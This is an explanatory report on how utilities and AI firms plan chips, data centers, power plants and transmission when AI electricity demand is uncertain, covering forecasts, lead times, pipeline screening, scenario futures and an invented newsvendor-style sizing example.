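# Planning Compute and Grid Capacity for AI When Future Demand Is Unknown

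## What must be decided before demand is known

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized computer chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply the chips with electricity and cooling. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". Planners decide how many chips, data centers, power plants and transmission lines to order, and when. All of these take time to build, so planners must order them before they know how much AI people will use.

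American electric utilities have little recent practice at planning for uncertain demand. Electricity use grew by well below 1 percent a year for more than two decades, according to *National Load Growth Report 2025*, a review of planners' forecasts by the consultancy Grid Strategies. Those forecasts now imply growth of 5.7 percent a year for five years, though forecasters disagree widely about how much of it will happen.

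### Megawatts, peaks and yearly energy

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a customer draws electricity or a power plant produces it, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. A customer that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. Seattle City Light's *Integrated Resource Plan 2026* (2026), the twenty-year plan of a city-owned utility, forecasts both load, the total energy customers use over a period, and peak demand, the most they use in any single hour of the year. Peak demand largely determines how much equipment a utility needs, but much of the money to pay for that equipment depends on how much energy customers use all year.

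Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 1 GW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, which compares the city with OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Seattle City Light, the utility, serves an area of 983,000 people, and its *2024 Annual Report* gives a peak of 2,027 MW on January 12, 2024. A campus that drew 1 GW around the clock would therefore use about as much energy in a year as Seattle, with half the peak demand.

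Real campuses come fairly close to that. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) puts the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, at 80 to 90 percent for data centers and 30 to 40 percent for homes. The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) did the study, and the data center firm CloudHQ paid for it. At 80 to 90 percent, a 1 GW campus uses 7 to 8 million megawatt-hours a year. In the study's illustrative calculation, 100 MW of new capacity pays for itself in about 13 years if it serves a data center, and about three years later if it serves homes.

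That result holds only if the data center arrives and stays. Load factor also compares a customer's average draw with its own peak, while a utility builds for the draw the customer requested. If a campus requests 1 GW but never takes more than 600 MW, its load factor can be 85 percent while 400 MW of the capacity built for it sits idle all year. Utilization, the share of capacity in use, accounts for that idle capacity.

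### Who orders what

Utilities order power plants, transmission lines, substations and transformers, and recover the cost through customers' bills over decades. In some regions one utility owns all of these. In others, separate companies own the plants, and a grid operator such as PJM Interconnection, the largest in the United States, holds auctions that pay them to have capacity ready. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two campuses with different arrangements. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which has 5 GW of planned computing capacity, the utility Entergy Louisiana is adding three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power, and Meta has agreed by contract to cover their cost. At Abilene, in the Texas market, the developer arranged its own generation, including about 360 MW of on-site gas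 turbines, alongside a grid connection.

AI and cloud companies order land, buildings, cooling equipment and, above all, chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

Chip makers and power equipment makers have to order factories and tooling, and they are a step further from the people who will eventually use the AI. Siemens Energy, a German manufacturer, plans to raise its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50 percent by 2030 (Penrod, August 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Its American rival GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A manufacturer that enlarges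 a factory because of such orders is betting on demand well into the 2030s.

Governments order less hardware, but their decisions change what everyone else orders. State commissions approve utilities' plants and prices, and legislatures set taxes. Georgia exempts qualifying data center equipment from sales tax, and at least nine states have considered repealing such incentives, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a June 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by E3 consultant Stephen Bessasparis. New York was then considering a one-year moratorium on large data centers. A utility in Georgia or New York therefore has to forecast legislation as well as customer demand.

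### The mismatch in lead times

Xie and co-authors give lead times, from order to use, of 12 to 24 months for a large AI data center and 3 to 7 years for additions to generation and transmission. If a company breaks ground on a data center in January 2027, it may want power as early as January 2028, but a plant that the utility orders the same day would start up between 2030 and 2034. For the two to open together, the utility would have to order the plant one to six years before the company broke ground, when the utility may have no signed customer and may not know who the customer will be.

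Both ranges leave out a good deal of variation. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites tracked by Epoch AI take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, so the slowest campuses take as long as the quickest power projects. Long transmission lines take longer than the upper range. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, Arne Olson of E3 cites a line between Idaho and Oregon that was still under construction after 19 years.

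| Asset | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data center | 12 to 24 months | Xie and colleagues |
| Gas turbine, from order to delivery | 3 years or more | Penrod |
| Large gas-fired power plant | About 4 years | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| Power plants in general | 4 to 6 years | Kleinman Center for Energy Policy |
| Overhead transmission line | More than 10 years | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
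| Most recent US nuclear expansion | Nearly 20 years | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |

Engineering explains only part of the delay. Olson points out that the public expects a say in what a line or plant costs, who pays and what it does to the land and air, and that a utility must study whether a new connection would harm existing customers. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, but that the average wait for power is four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. A developer can avoid waiting for a transmission line by putting generators on its own site, but it must join the same queue as the utilities for turbines.

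### Why mistakes are hard to undo

The mismatch is more than a nuisance because concrete, foundations and wires can't be returned or moved to another site. A transmission line to a particular campus has no other use if the campus never opens, and a half-finished power plant is worth little to anyone. Some purchases are easier to undo, because a manufacturer with a full order book can probably sell a cancelled turbine to someone else, and a company can move chips from one building to another.

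Planners call it overbuild when capacity turns out to exceed demand, and underbuild when it falls short. A stranded asset is equipment that someone must still pay for even though the demand it was built for did not appear.

The Pacific Northwest has had stranded assets for four decades. According to the Bulletin article, forecasters there in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7 percent a year, as it had for twenty years. The Washington Public Power Supply System began five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s, only one plant was finished, and in July 1983 the utility announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers in the region still pay every month for reactors that never produced any electricity. The forecasters were not careless, since they relied on a long and steady record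 of demand, but no one has such a record for AI.

Ordinary growth can fill spare capacity, but how quickly depends on how much was overbuilt. Olson describes a medium-sized utility with a million customers and a peak of 5,000 MW, which might add 100 to 200 MW a year at most from ordinary growth. Even that is generous, since growth of 1 to 2 percent would add only 50 to 100 MW. If the utility built 250 MW too much, it would need a year or two to grow into it. If it built 2,500 MW for ten large customers who never came, it would need more than twelve years at 200 MW a year, or twenty-five at 100 MW.

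### Large loads come in lumps

The ten customers in that example are large loads, the industry's term for single customers, usually data centers, big enough to change a utility's plans. There is no agreed threshold, and Ramirez has seen utilities use values from 1 MW to 100 MW. He thinks a load's size relative to the system matters more, since 200 MW is a small addition to a regional grid and a very large one to a small utility.

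Size matters because the errors in many small independent forecasts tend to cancel, by the law of large numbers. Among a million households, some use more electricity than the utility expected and others less, so the total comes out close to the forecast. The error in forecasting a single 250 MW data center doesn't average out this way because, as Olson says, the data center either comes online or it doesn't.

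If customers arrive independently, total load is harder to predict when it depends on a few large projects than on many small customers. Suppose each of ten 250 MW projects has an even chance of arriving. The utility expects 1,250 MW. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the expected value, is 250 × √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 395 MW, nearly a third of the expected load. If the same 2,500 MW of possible load were split among 10,000 customers of 0.25 MW each, with the same even chances, the standard deviation would be 12.5 MW, or 1 percent of the expected load.

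Even this calculation understates the risk of the large projects, because it treats them as independent. Ten data centers that all rely on continued growth in AI may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the utility gets either 2,500 MW or nothing, and the standard deviation rises to 1,250 MW, as large as the expected load itself. Adding more projects of the same kind would not reduce the standard deviation relative to the expected load.

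A good national forecast is of limited use to an engineer who has to size one substation, because it does not show where data centers will connect. Olson says that developers may file ten requests with different utilities for every one or two data centers they intend to build, because asking is the only way to find out what a connection would cost. When a project goes to one state instead of another, the national total is the same, but the utility in the first state has a shortage and the utility in the second has an idle substation. Xie and co-authors say that errors about where and when these loads connect "do not average out", because the loads cluster. They put the density of the Abilene campus at about 700 MW per square mile, compared with roughly 36 for New York City as a whole.

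### Risk and deep uncertainty

Most later writers start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer can measure the chance of a fire because it can group thousands of similar houses. When a situation is close to unique, there is no such group, and people rely on judgment.

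Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, later defined the second category more exactly. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces relate to one another, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. For capacity planning, the uncertainty about probabilities matters most.

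A planner can always name a probability, and Knight observed that people turn their opinions into odds and then treat them like any other odds. But if a utility gives a data center boom a 70 percent chance and a consumer advocate gives it 30 percent, no record exists to show which of them is right, and the plan that looks cheapest may depend on which estimate goes into the model.

Some factors in planning AI capacity are still risks in Knight's sense. Utilities have long records of weather and power plant breakdowns, enough to plan for a standard such as one day of shortage in ten years. Ordinary growth among existing customers is also this kind of risk. The hourly power draw of data centers already running is increasingly one too, although Xie and co-authors found that its pattern varies with the type of AI work.

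The share of proposed data centers that will open falls somewhere in between. A utility with enough historical data could treat it as a risk, much as it can with proposed wind, solar and storage projects, fewer than a quarter of which have historically reached operation. But there is little historical data on data centers. Bessasparis notes that no complete national inventory of them exists and that many utilities did not track them as a separate category until recently.

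How much AI people will want, and how much electricity it will take to supply, is deeply uncertain. Even the direction of some effects is disputed. More efficient chips and models use less energy for each task, but they also make AI cheaper, which may attract enough new use to raise total energy use. Competition between AI companies, equipment shortages and policy changes will also affect how much electricity AI needs, and no one can estimate their probabilities from past frequencies. The parties also disagree about which outcomes would be worst, so they could choose different plans even if they agreed on every probability. A utility's engineers worry most about blackouts and households about their bills, while an AI company may fear falling behind its rivals more than paying for idle equipment.

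## Estimating the range of future demand

Planners can estimate a plausible range of future demand even when they cannot agree on how likely each level is. Forecasters mainly do this by adding up the data centers that developers propose to build, estimating how many AI chips manufacturers will deliver, or projecting how much people will use AI and pay for it.

In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) found that the lowest and highest forecasts of American data center capacity in 2030 differ by more than 100 GW, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) and the trade publication Utility Dive. That gap is about twice the country's total capacity at the end of 2025, which was just over 47 GW.

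### Adding up proposed projects

Some forecasters list the data centers that developers are running, building or planning, then estimate what share will open. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization for the power industry, did this state by state. Its three scenarios for 2030 use the same list of projects but differ in how many developers finish, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

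| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centers' share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most open | 25% open | None open | 9% |
| Medium | All open | 75% open | 10% open | 13% |
| High | All open | All open | 30% open | 17% |

Data centers use 4 to 5 percent of U.S. electricity today. They used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million megawatt-hours) in 2024 and could use about 380 to 790 TWh in 2030.

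EPRI's completion rates are assumptions. The biggest is the share of projects in advanced planning that will open, which ranges from a quarter to all. The method also leaves out unannounced projects. These matter little for 2028, because a large campus that opens then must already have land and equipment, but they could make up much of the demand in 2035. EPRI stopped at 2030 partly for this reason.

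BNEF's main forecast also starts from projects but goes further, to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. The median project among the 100 is 8.7 times as large as anything its developer has finished. BNEF does not expect inexperience alone to cause cancellations, but it does make delays and failures more likely.

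### Tracing chip deliveries

Other forecasters estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will ship, multiply by the power each chip draws, add cooling and other equipment, and divide the total among countries. If manufacturers shipped 10 million chips in a year and each needed 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the chips would need 15 GW of data center capacity. This method avoids the double counting common in lists of projects, because a chip can run in only one place.

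St. John, in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem*, reports that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used this approach in December 2024 and estimated that data centers would use 6.7 to 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from about 4.4 percent. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, found that EPRI's project-based range roughly matches the laboratory's through 2028. The two methods should agree over such a short period because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started many of the buildings.

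BNEF also forecast American data center capacity from expected chip sales. This forecast exceeds its project-based one by 42 GW in 2030 and by 63 GW in 2033, when it reaches 207 GW. BNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints, because companies will want to install more chips than developers can supply with power. It thinks the true gap is even larger, since the chip-based forecast covers only AI servers.

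Estimating new US capacity from a chip sales forecast assumes that the chips are sold and switched on in the expected places. Buyers might buy fewer chips, send more abroad, or replace old chips with new ones in existing buildings. In each case, the United States would need less new capacity than the sales forecast implies.

Comparing announced projects with chip supply can also show that the list is inflated. London Economics, a consultancy working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, calculated in 2025 that the data centers announced for 2030 would require 90 percent of the world's chip supply. It called this "unrealistic", Utility Dive reports. A year later, BNEF found more chips than data centers to put them in. The findings are compatible because London Economics counted everything developers had announced, while BNEF counted only what it expected them to finish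 and used a newer forecast of chip sales.

### Projecting use and revenue

The most direct way to estimate future demand is to multiply the number of tasks people will give AI by the electricity each task needs, but neither number is well known. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. However, major AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year.

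The IEA estimates that video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text reply. Suppose an AI company receives 100 text queries that use one unit of energy each. If one of them is replaced by an agent task that uses 1,000 units, the total rises from 100 units to 1,099. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring it back to about 110. A small error in forecasting the mix of tasks can therefore cause a large error in the forecast of total electricity use.

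Text generation alone could not justify the expected growth in demand. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) notes that the electricity data centers use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The IEA's projection depends on new and heavier uses, such as agents.

Revenue offers another check. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment costs about $44 billion per gigawatt. To recover that cost in five years, a company needs roughly $9 billion a year from each gigawatt, before it pays for electricity or staff. At that rate, $90 billion of annual revenue would support at most 10 GW. But companies build for the revenue they expect in later years, often with borrowed money, so present revenue is a poor guide to what they will order, though it is a better guide to whether they can keep ordering.

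### Why published forecasts disagree

Forecasts differ partly because they start from different estimates of current use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* estimates that American data centers used 366 TWh in 2025, about twice EPRI's estimate for 2024. One year of growth cannot explain that gap, so the two organizations are probably counting different things. EPRI's Low scenario and S&P's base forecast both show electricity use roughly doubling by 2030, but EPRI's reaches 380 TWh and S&P's reaches 728 TWh.

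Capacity figures are also hard to compare. BNEF expects 118 GW of data centers to use about 12 percent of American electricity in 2030, while in EPRI's High scenario 132 GW use 17 percent. Per gigawatt, EPRI's data centers use about a quarter more electricity. EPRI's capacity figure counts only the computing equipment and leaves out the power used to cool it, which probably explains some of the difference. Comparing only the capacity figures would therefore understate how far apart the forecasts are.

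Global forecasts involve other assumptions. In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gave a Base Case of 945 TWh for 2030 and three alternatives, which are Lift-Off (faster AI adoption and fewer bottlenecks), High Efficiency (better hardware and software), and Headwinds (slower adoption and more bottlenecks). Data center electricity use more than doubles by 2030 in the Base Case and triples in Lift-Off. The agency's latest figure, from November 2026, is roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7 percent of the world's electricity demand.

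Some AI researchers project much higher demand by extrapolating the growth in computing power used to train the largest models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a single training cluster might draw 100 GW by around 2030. Running at that power all year, it would use 876 TWh, more than all the country's data centers would use in EPRI's High scenario.

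Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing and energy who worked on the Berkeley study, distrusts this kind of reasoning. He told St. John that consultancies' high forecasts extend a recent growth rate and ignore physical and financial limits. The objection applies at least as strongly to a 100 GW cluster. But an extrapolation does not depend on what developers have announced so far, so planners can use it to consider a future that no list of projects includes.

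### How far forecasters have revised

Nearly all the recent revisions have been upward.

BNEF has revised its forecast the most. In December 2025 it expected 106 GW of American capacity in 2035, 36 percent more than it had forecast in April, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?*. The April forecast for 2035 was therefore about 78 GW, which was also BNEF's December forecast for 2030. In eight months, BNEF had come to expect the country to reach that level five years earlier. Seven months after the December forecast, it raised the 2035 figure by another 83 percent, to 194 GW.

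EPRI describes its new range as about 60 percent higher than its 2024 range. The 2024 study gave shares of 4.6 to 9.1 percent of American electricity, according to the World Resources Institute (WRI), and the shares EPRI publishes have nearly doubled since then. WRI also reports that utilities' combined forecasts of five-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 38 GW in 2023 to 128 GW in 2024. *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that S&P raised its projection by more than a third between one October and the following April.

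| Forecast | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2035 | 78 GW (April 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) | Up about 150% |
| BloombergNEF, US capacity in 2030 | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | Up 52% |
| EPRI, US share in 2030 | 4.6–9.1% (2024) | 9–17% (February 2026) | Up about 60% by EPRI's count |
| IEA, world electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | About 1,000 TWh (November 2026) | Up about 6% |

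These revisions aren't independent evidence. BNEF's biggest reason was that developers had added 101 GW to the American pipeline since December, and EPRI gave a similar reason. If speculative proposals inflate that pipeline, every forecaster who counts projects will revise upward at about the same time.

The IEA has hardly changed its projections because it gives more weight to shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. A peer reviewer of the 2025 report noted in currentclimatedp's newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* that the only significant revision in spring 2026 was to lower Lift-Off, its fast-growth scenario, in the near term. But the agency sees room for higher demand after 2030, once manufacturers have relieved the shortages.

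### Screening a pipeline step by step

A utility usually starts forecasting demand in its territory from its pipeline, the list of data centers that have asked it for power. The pipeline's total can be implausibly large. In May 2026, Georgia Power's list of large loads could have demanded more than 68 GW by 2032, about four times the highest peak the utility has ever served, according to *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, a review by the clean energy nonprofit RMI. More than 60 GW of that was still in early technical review, without binding contracts or financial commitments. To serve the full list, Georgia Power would have to connect over 11 GW a year, compared with about 100 MW of large loads a year before 2021.

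Planners start by removing duplicate requests, which developers file with several utilities for the same data center. A utility can find repeated requests in its own files by comparing sites and developers, but it cannot see its neighbors' files, and developers rarely disclose their other options. Pennsylvania has passed a law that lets its utility regulator see contracts and coordinate with PJM and other states to keep two utilities from planning for the same project.

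Next they sort the remaining projects by commitment. PJM began doing this in its 2026 long-term forecast. For a project that expects to open within three years, it requires a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or construction contract. A project due later must show progress, such as control of a site or a deposit, or PJM counts only part of its load. The looser rule makes sense because few customers sign contracts for 2034 in 2026. A utility that counted only signed contracts would forecast almost no new demand in the 2030s and might build too little. Some utilities make the sorting easier with tariffs that charge developers for keeping a speculative request on the list.

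Planners then multiply each group's capacity by the share they expect to open. Evidence for these shares is limited, but it gives reason for caution. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI found that more than 60 percent of the data center capacity originally planned for 2027 was not yet under construction.

Even the data centers that open tend to open late and draw less power than requested. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, checked large loads that were due between 2022 and 2024. On average, they came online about 220 days late, and data centers reached about half of their requested load. ERCOT's 2025 forecast therefore delays contracted loads by 180 days and counts half of what customers request, which leaves 37 percent of the load requested for 2030. A planner who uses the 50 percent figure should check whether it already reflects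 cancelled projects. If it does, applying a completion rate as well would discount for the same cancellations twice.

The final step is to back-test the discounts by comparing old forecasts with what happened, then adjust them. ERCOT's figures come from this kind of test, but they describe data centers planned before the current boom. The newer campuses are much larger, and many have inexperienced developers who may fall even further behind schedule. But data centers fill with servers over several years, so some of the Texas sites may still reach the load they requested.

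In a hypothetical example, a utility's customers have requested 6,000 MW for the end of 2030. Planners find that 1,000 MW of this is duplicate requests. Of the other 5,000 MW, 1,000 MW is under construction, 1,500 MW is in advanced planning and 2,500 MW is in early planning. The table applies EPRI's completion rules, with "most" taken to mean 90 percent, and adds this report's own assumptions about delay and actual power draw.

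| Megawatts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, without duplicates | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Under construction that opens | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Advanced planning that opens | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| Early planning that opens | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Opens eventually | 1,275 | 2,375 | 3,250 |
| Opens by the end of 2030, after delays | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,250 |
| Share of the request that customers use | 40% | 50% | 70% |
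| Load in 2030 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,275 |

The utility started with 6,000 MW of requests and arrived at a middle estimate of 1,000 MW. Its high estimate is nearly six times its low one, even though both come from the same list of requests. If a back-test later showed that customers use 65 percent of what they request, the middle estimate would rise to 1,300 MW.

### What moves all the projects together

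Much of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect all projects, although each discount in the table seems to depend on individual circumstances, such as whether a developer can get a permit.

Future electricity demand depends partly on how efficient AI becomes. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Whether total electricity use falls as a result depends on the rebound effect, the extra use that cheaper AI attracts. Economists measure how strongly people respond to price with the elasticity of demand, ε. If the price of a task falls tenfold, use grows by a factor of 10^ε. If energy per task falls in step with price, total energy use changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1).

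If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, total energy use falls to 63 percent of its old level with an elasticity of 0.8 and rises to 158 percent with an elasticity of 1.2. After three years at that rate, the totals would be 25 percent and about 400 percent. A modest disagreement about how customers behave thus produces a sixteenfold difference in energy use. Actual growth could not vary that widely, because chips and power plants take time to build, but the calculation shows why experts who agree about efficiency can disagree about whether demand will rise.

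Adoption and new capabilities also affect every project at once. When agents become good enough to do useful work, customers of all the AI companies can start using far more computing power within months. A new model that does the same work with much less computing would also affect all the companies.

Financing may be the factor that changes fastest. Large cloud companies and newer firms that rent out AI computing plan to spend $715 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 75 percent. The IEA calculates in its report *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that this will absorb almost all the cash the big companies generate, so they are borrowing more. Investors grew more cautious in late 2025, and the newer firms lost almost all of the stock market gains they had made since March. If lenders pulled back, developers across the country would stop work in the same year. The invented utility's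 completion rate for advanced projects might then drop from 75 percent to 25 percent, which would put it in the low column.

A planner should vary the rows of the table together, because a shortage of money would lower the completion rate, lengthen delays and leave the finished buildings emptier.

### The record of past forecasts

People have overestimated computing's electricity use before. Koomey recalls refuting claims, in the dot-com era, that information technology would use half of America's electricity within ten years. By about 2020, data centers were using 1 to 2 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, since information technology also includes computers in homes and offices, but those computers could not have made up the difference.

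WRI reports that data centers' electricity use rose 90 percent between 2000 and 2005 and another 24 percent by 2009. It then stayed roughly flat worldwide from 2010 to 2018, even as demand for computing soared, because operators adopted more efficient technology. Forecasts that extended the trend of the preceding years would have badly overestimated electricity use in the 2010s and missed the present growth.

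Forecasters also have reasons to predict high demand. Most American utilities earn a regulated profit on what they build, and St. John reports that many overestimated demand growth during the past decade. Consultancies sell advice to companies that want to hear about growth.

The latest errors, however, have been underestimates. Installed American capacity at the end of 2025 was 16 percent higher than BNEF had forecast. The biggest miss was in Texas, where BNEF expected 7.4 GW and now estimates 8.9 GW. The forecast looked only a short way ahead, and developers had already started most of the buildings it covered. The IEA did better. Its projection matched worldwide growth of 17 percent in 2025, though a single year is a weak test of a forecast for 2030.

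Planners cannot safely correct new forecasts from the past record. Trimming every forecast because of the experience of the 1990s would have been wrong in 2025, and adding 16 percent because of 2025 relies on a single year.

### Writing futures to test a plan on

E3's *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (2025) advises utilities to define a credible range of demand, rather than look for one correct forecast, by varying when projects open, whether they are completed and how they operate. Federal rules for regional transmission planning already require at least three long-term scenarios. Three may not be enough if they are low, medium and high versions of the same forecast, because people tend to settle on the middle one.

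A more useful set begins with the quantity that the decision depends on. For a substation, this is peak load at one location in particular years. The planner then describes how the main drivers might develop, keeps together those that move together, and follows each story through time. For the invented utility, five futures might look like this:

| Future | What happens | Data center load in 2030 | Load in 2035 |
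|---|---|---|---|
| Early bust | Investors pull back in 2028 and few new projects start | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Steady growth | Efficiency offsets much of the growth in use | 1,000 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Late surge | Growth is steady until 2030, then agents multiply demand | 1,000 MW | 4,500 MW |
| Boom | Nearly every serious project opens, and more follow | 2,275 MW | 4,500 MW |
| Boom and bust | Customers arrive quickly, then close or move away | 2,275 MW | 900 MW |

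The list of futures should include unlikely ones, as long as they are physically possible. Supply limits help test whether a future is possible. BNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year. Five years at that pace would raise capacity from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 97 GW, so the 118 GW that BNEF expects for 2030 would require either faster connections or about 21 GW of data centers running on their own generators. A planner who includes a boom needs to say which of these makes it possible. The slower futures should include local opposition to data centers, because it can also limit supply.

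At this stage the planner leaves out probabilities, since the parties would only argue about them. It is more useful to see when the futures diverge. Load is 1,000 MW in 2030 under both steady growth and the late surge, so the utility could not tell them apart by load alone that year, but one would require more than twice as much capacity as the other in 2035.

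## Weighing too much capacity against too little

To decide how much to build, a planner needs to know the costs of building too much and of building too little. These costs differ, and different people often pay them.

### What idle capacity costs

An idle power plant saves its owner little except fuel, because interest, depreciation and basic maintenance continue. A utility that owns its plants normally recovers these costs through its rates. If a planned large data center never opens, the utility must recover the same costs from fewer sales, so each unit of electricity becomes more expensive. London Economics International (2025) concluded that the cost would probably fall on other customers, although contracts and special tariffs can move some of it to the data centers.

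Georgia Power warned its regulators in testimony that rates could rise if it finished buying new generators and the customers for them did not appear. According to E3 (2025), the utility's expected large loads shrank by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline.

### What a shortage costs

The most visible effect of a shortage is a blackout. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above the level planners had prepared for, and grid operators ordered utilities to cut off customers on two days. Nearly half a million people lost power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

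A shortage usually leads first to thinner reserves and higher prices. In its July 2026 auction of capacity for 2028 and 2029, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, and the price reached the maximum regulators allow (PJM, 2026). According to the American Public Power Association, this auction and the one before it were the first in which the whole PJM region fell short. PJM still expects to have 14.7 percent more capacity than its forecast peak demand, so the shortfall makes outages more likely but not certain.

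All of PJM's customers pay for this scarcity. The region's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Some of those data centers do not exist yet. PJM buys capacity ahead of time to meet a forecast, so an inflated forecast can raise prices just as a real shortage would. Joe Bowring, who heads the monitor, said that nobody really knew how much of the forecast was speculative (Levy, 2025, *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*). In January 2026, weeks after an auction produced record prices, PJM lowered its forecast for demand growth (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy).

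Delays in supplying power also cause losses. A data center that cannot get power pays no electricity bills and employs few people, and its developer may go elsewhere or buy its own generators. *Powering AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a 2025 survey of power industry leaders in which nearly 60 percent of respondents expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even after a grid connection became available. If they follow through, a utility could permanently lose some sales because of a few years of shortage.

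### An invented example

Suppose a utility must decide today how much capacity to build for new large loads, which will turn out to need 1, 3 or 6 GW. Each gigawatt it builds costs $0.25 billion a year, used or not. Each gigawatt of demand it can't serve costs $0.60 billion a year in lost sales, delayed projects, emergency purchases and a higher risk of outages. These numbers are invented.

| Yearly cost, $ billion | 1 GW needed | 3 GW needed | 6 GW needed |
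|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 GW | 0.25 | 1.45 | 3.25 |
| Build 3 GW | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| Build 6 GW | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the utility builds 1 GW and customers need 3 GW, for example, it pays $0.25 billion for what it built and $1.20 billion for the 2 GW it can't serve. Building 6 GW costs the same in every scenario because nobody goes without power.

### Choosing a size when the odds are known

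Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a shopkeeper who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless, and running out means losing sales.

The utility can work out how much to build by considering one gigawatt at a time. An extra gigawatt costs $0.25 billion whether or not customers need it, and saves $0.60 billion if they do. Building it therefore pays when the probability that they will need it is above 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42. The utility should keep adding capacity until the chance that it has enough reaches 1 − 0.42, or about 0.58.

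The general rule uses the cost of being wrong by one gigawatt in each direction. A gigawatt too many wastes $0.25 billion. A gigawatt too few costs $0.60 billion but saves the $0.25 billion that building it would have cost, for a net loss of $0.35 billion. The planner should build up to the point where

chance that capacity covers demand = cost of shortage / (cost of shortage + cost of excess) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.58.

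If the three futures are equally likely, 1 GW has a 0.33 probability of being enough, and 3 GW has a 0.67 probability. The utility should build 3 GW, the smallest plan whose probability reaches 0.58. That plan also has the lowest average cost, at $1.35 billion a year, compared with $1.65 billion for 1 GW and $1.50 billion for 6 GW.

How much to build depends on how likely each level of demand is. A utility that sees a 70 percent chance that demand will reach 6 GW should build 6 GW. A consumer advocate who puts that chance at 30 percent, and thinks demand will otherwise probably be 3 GW, would build 3 GW.

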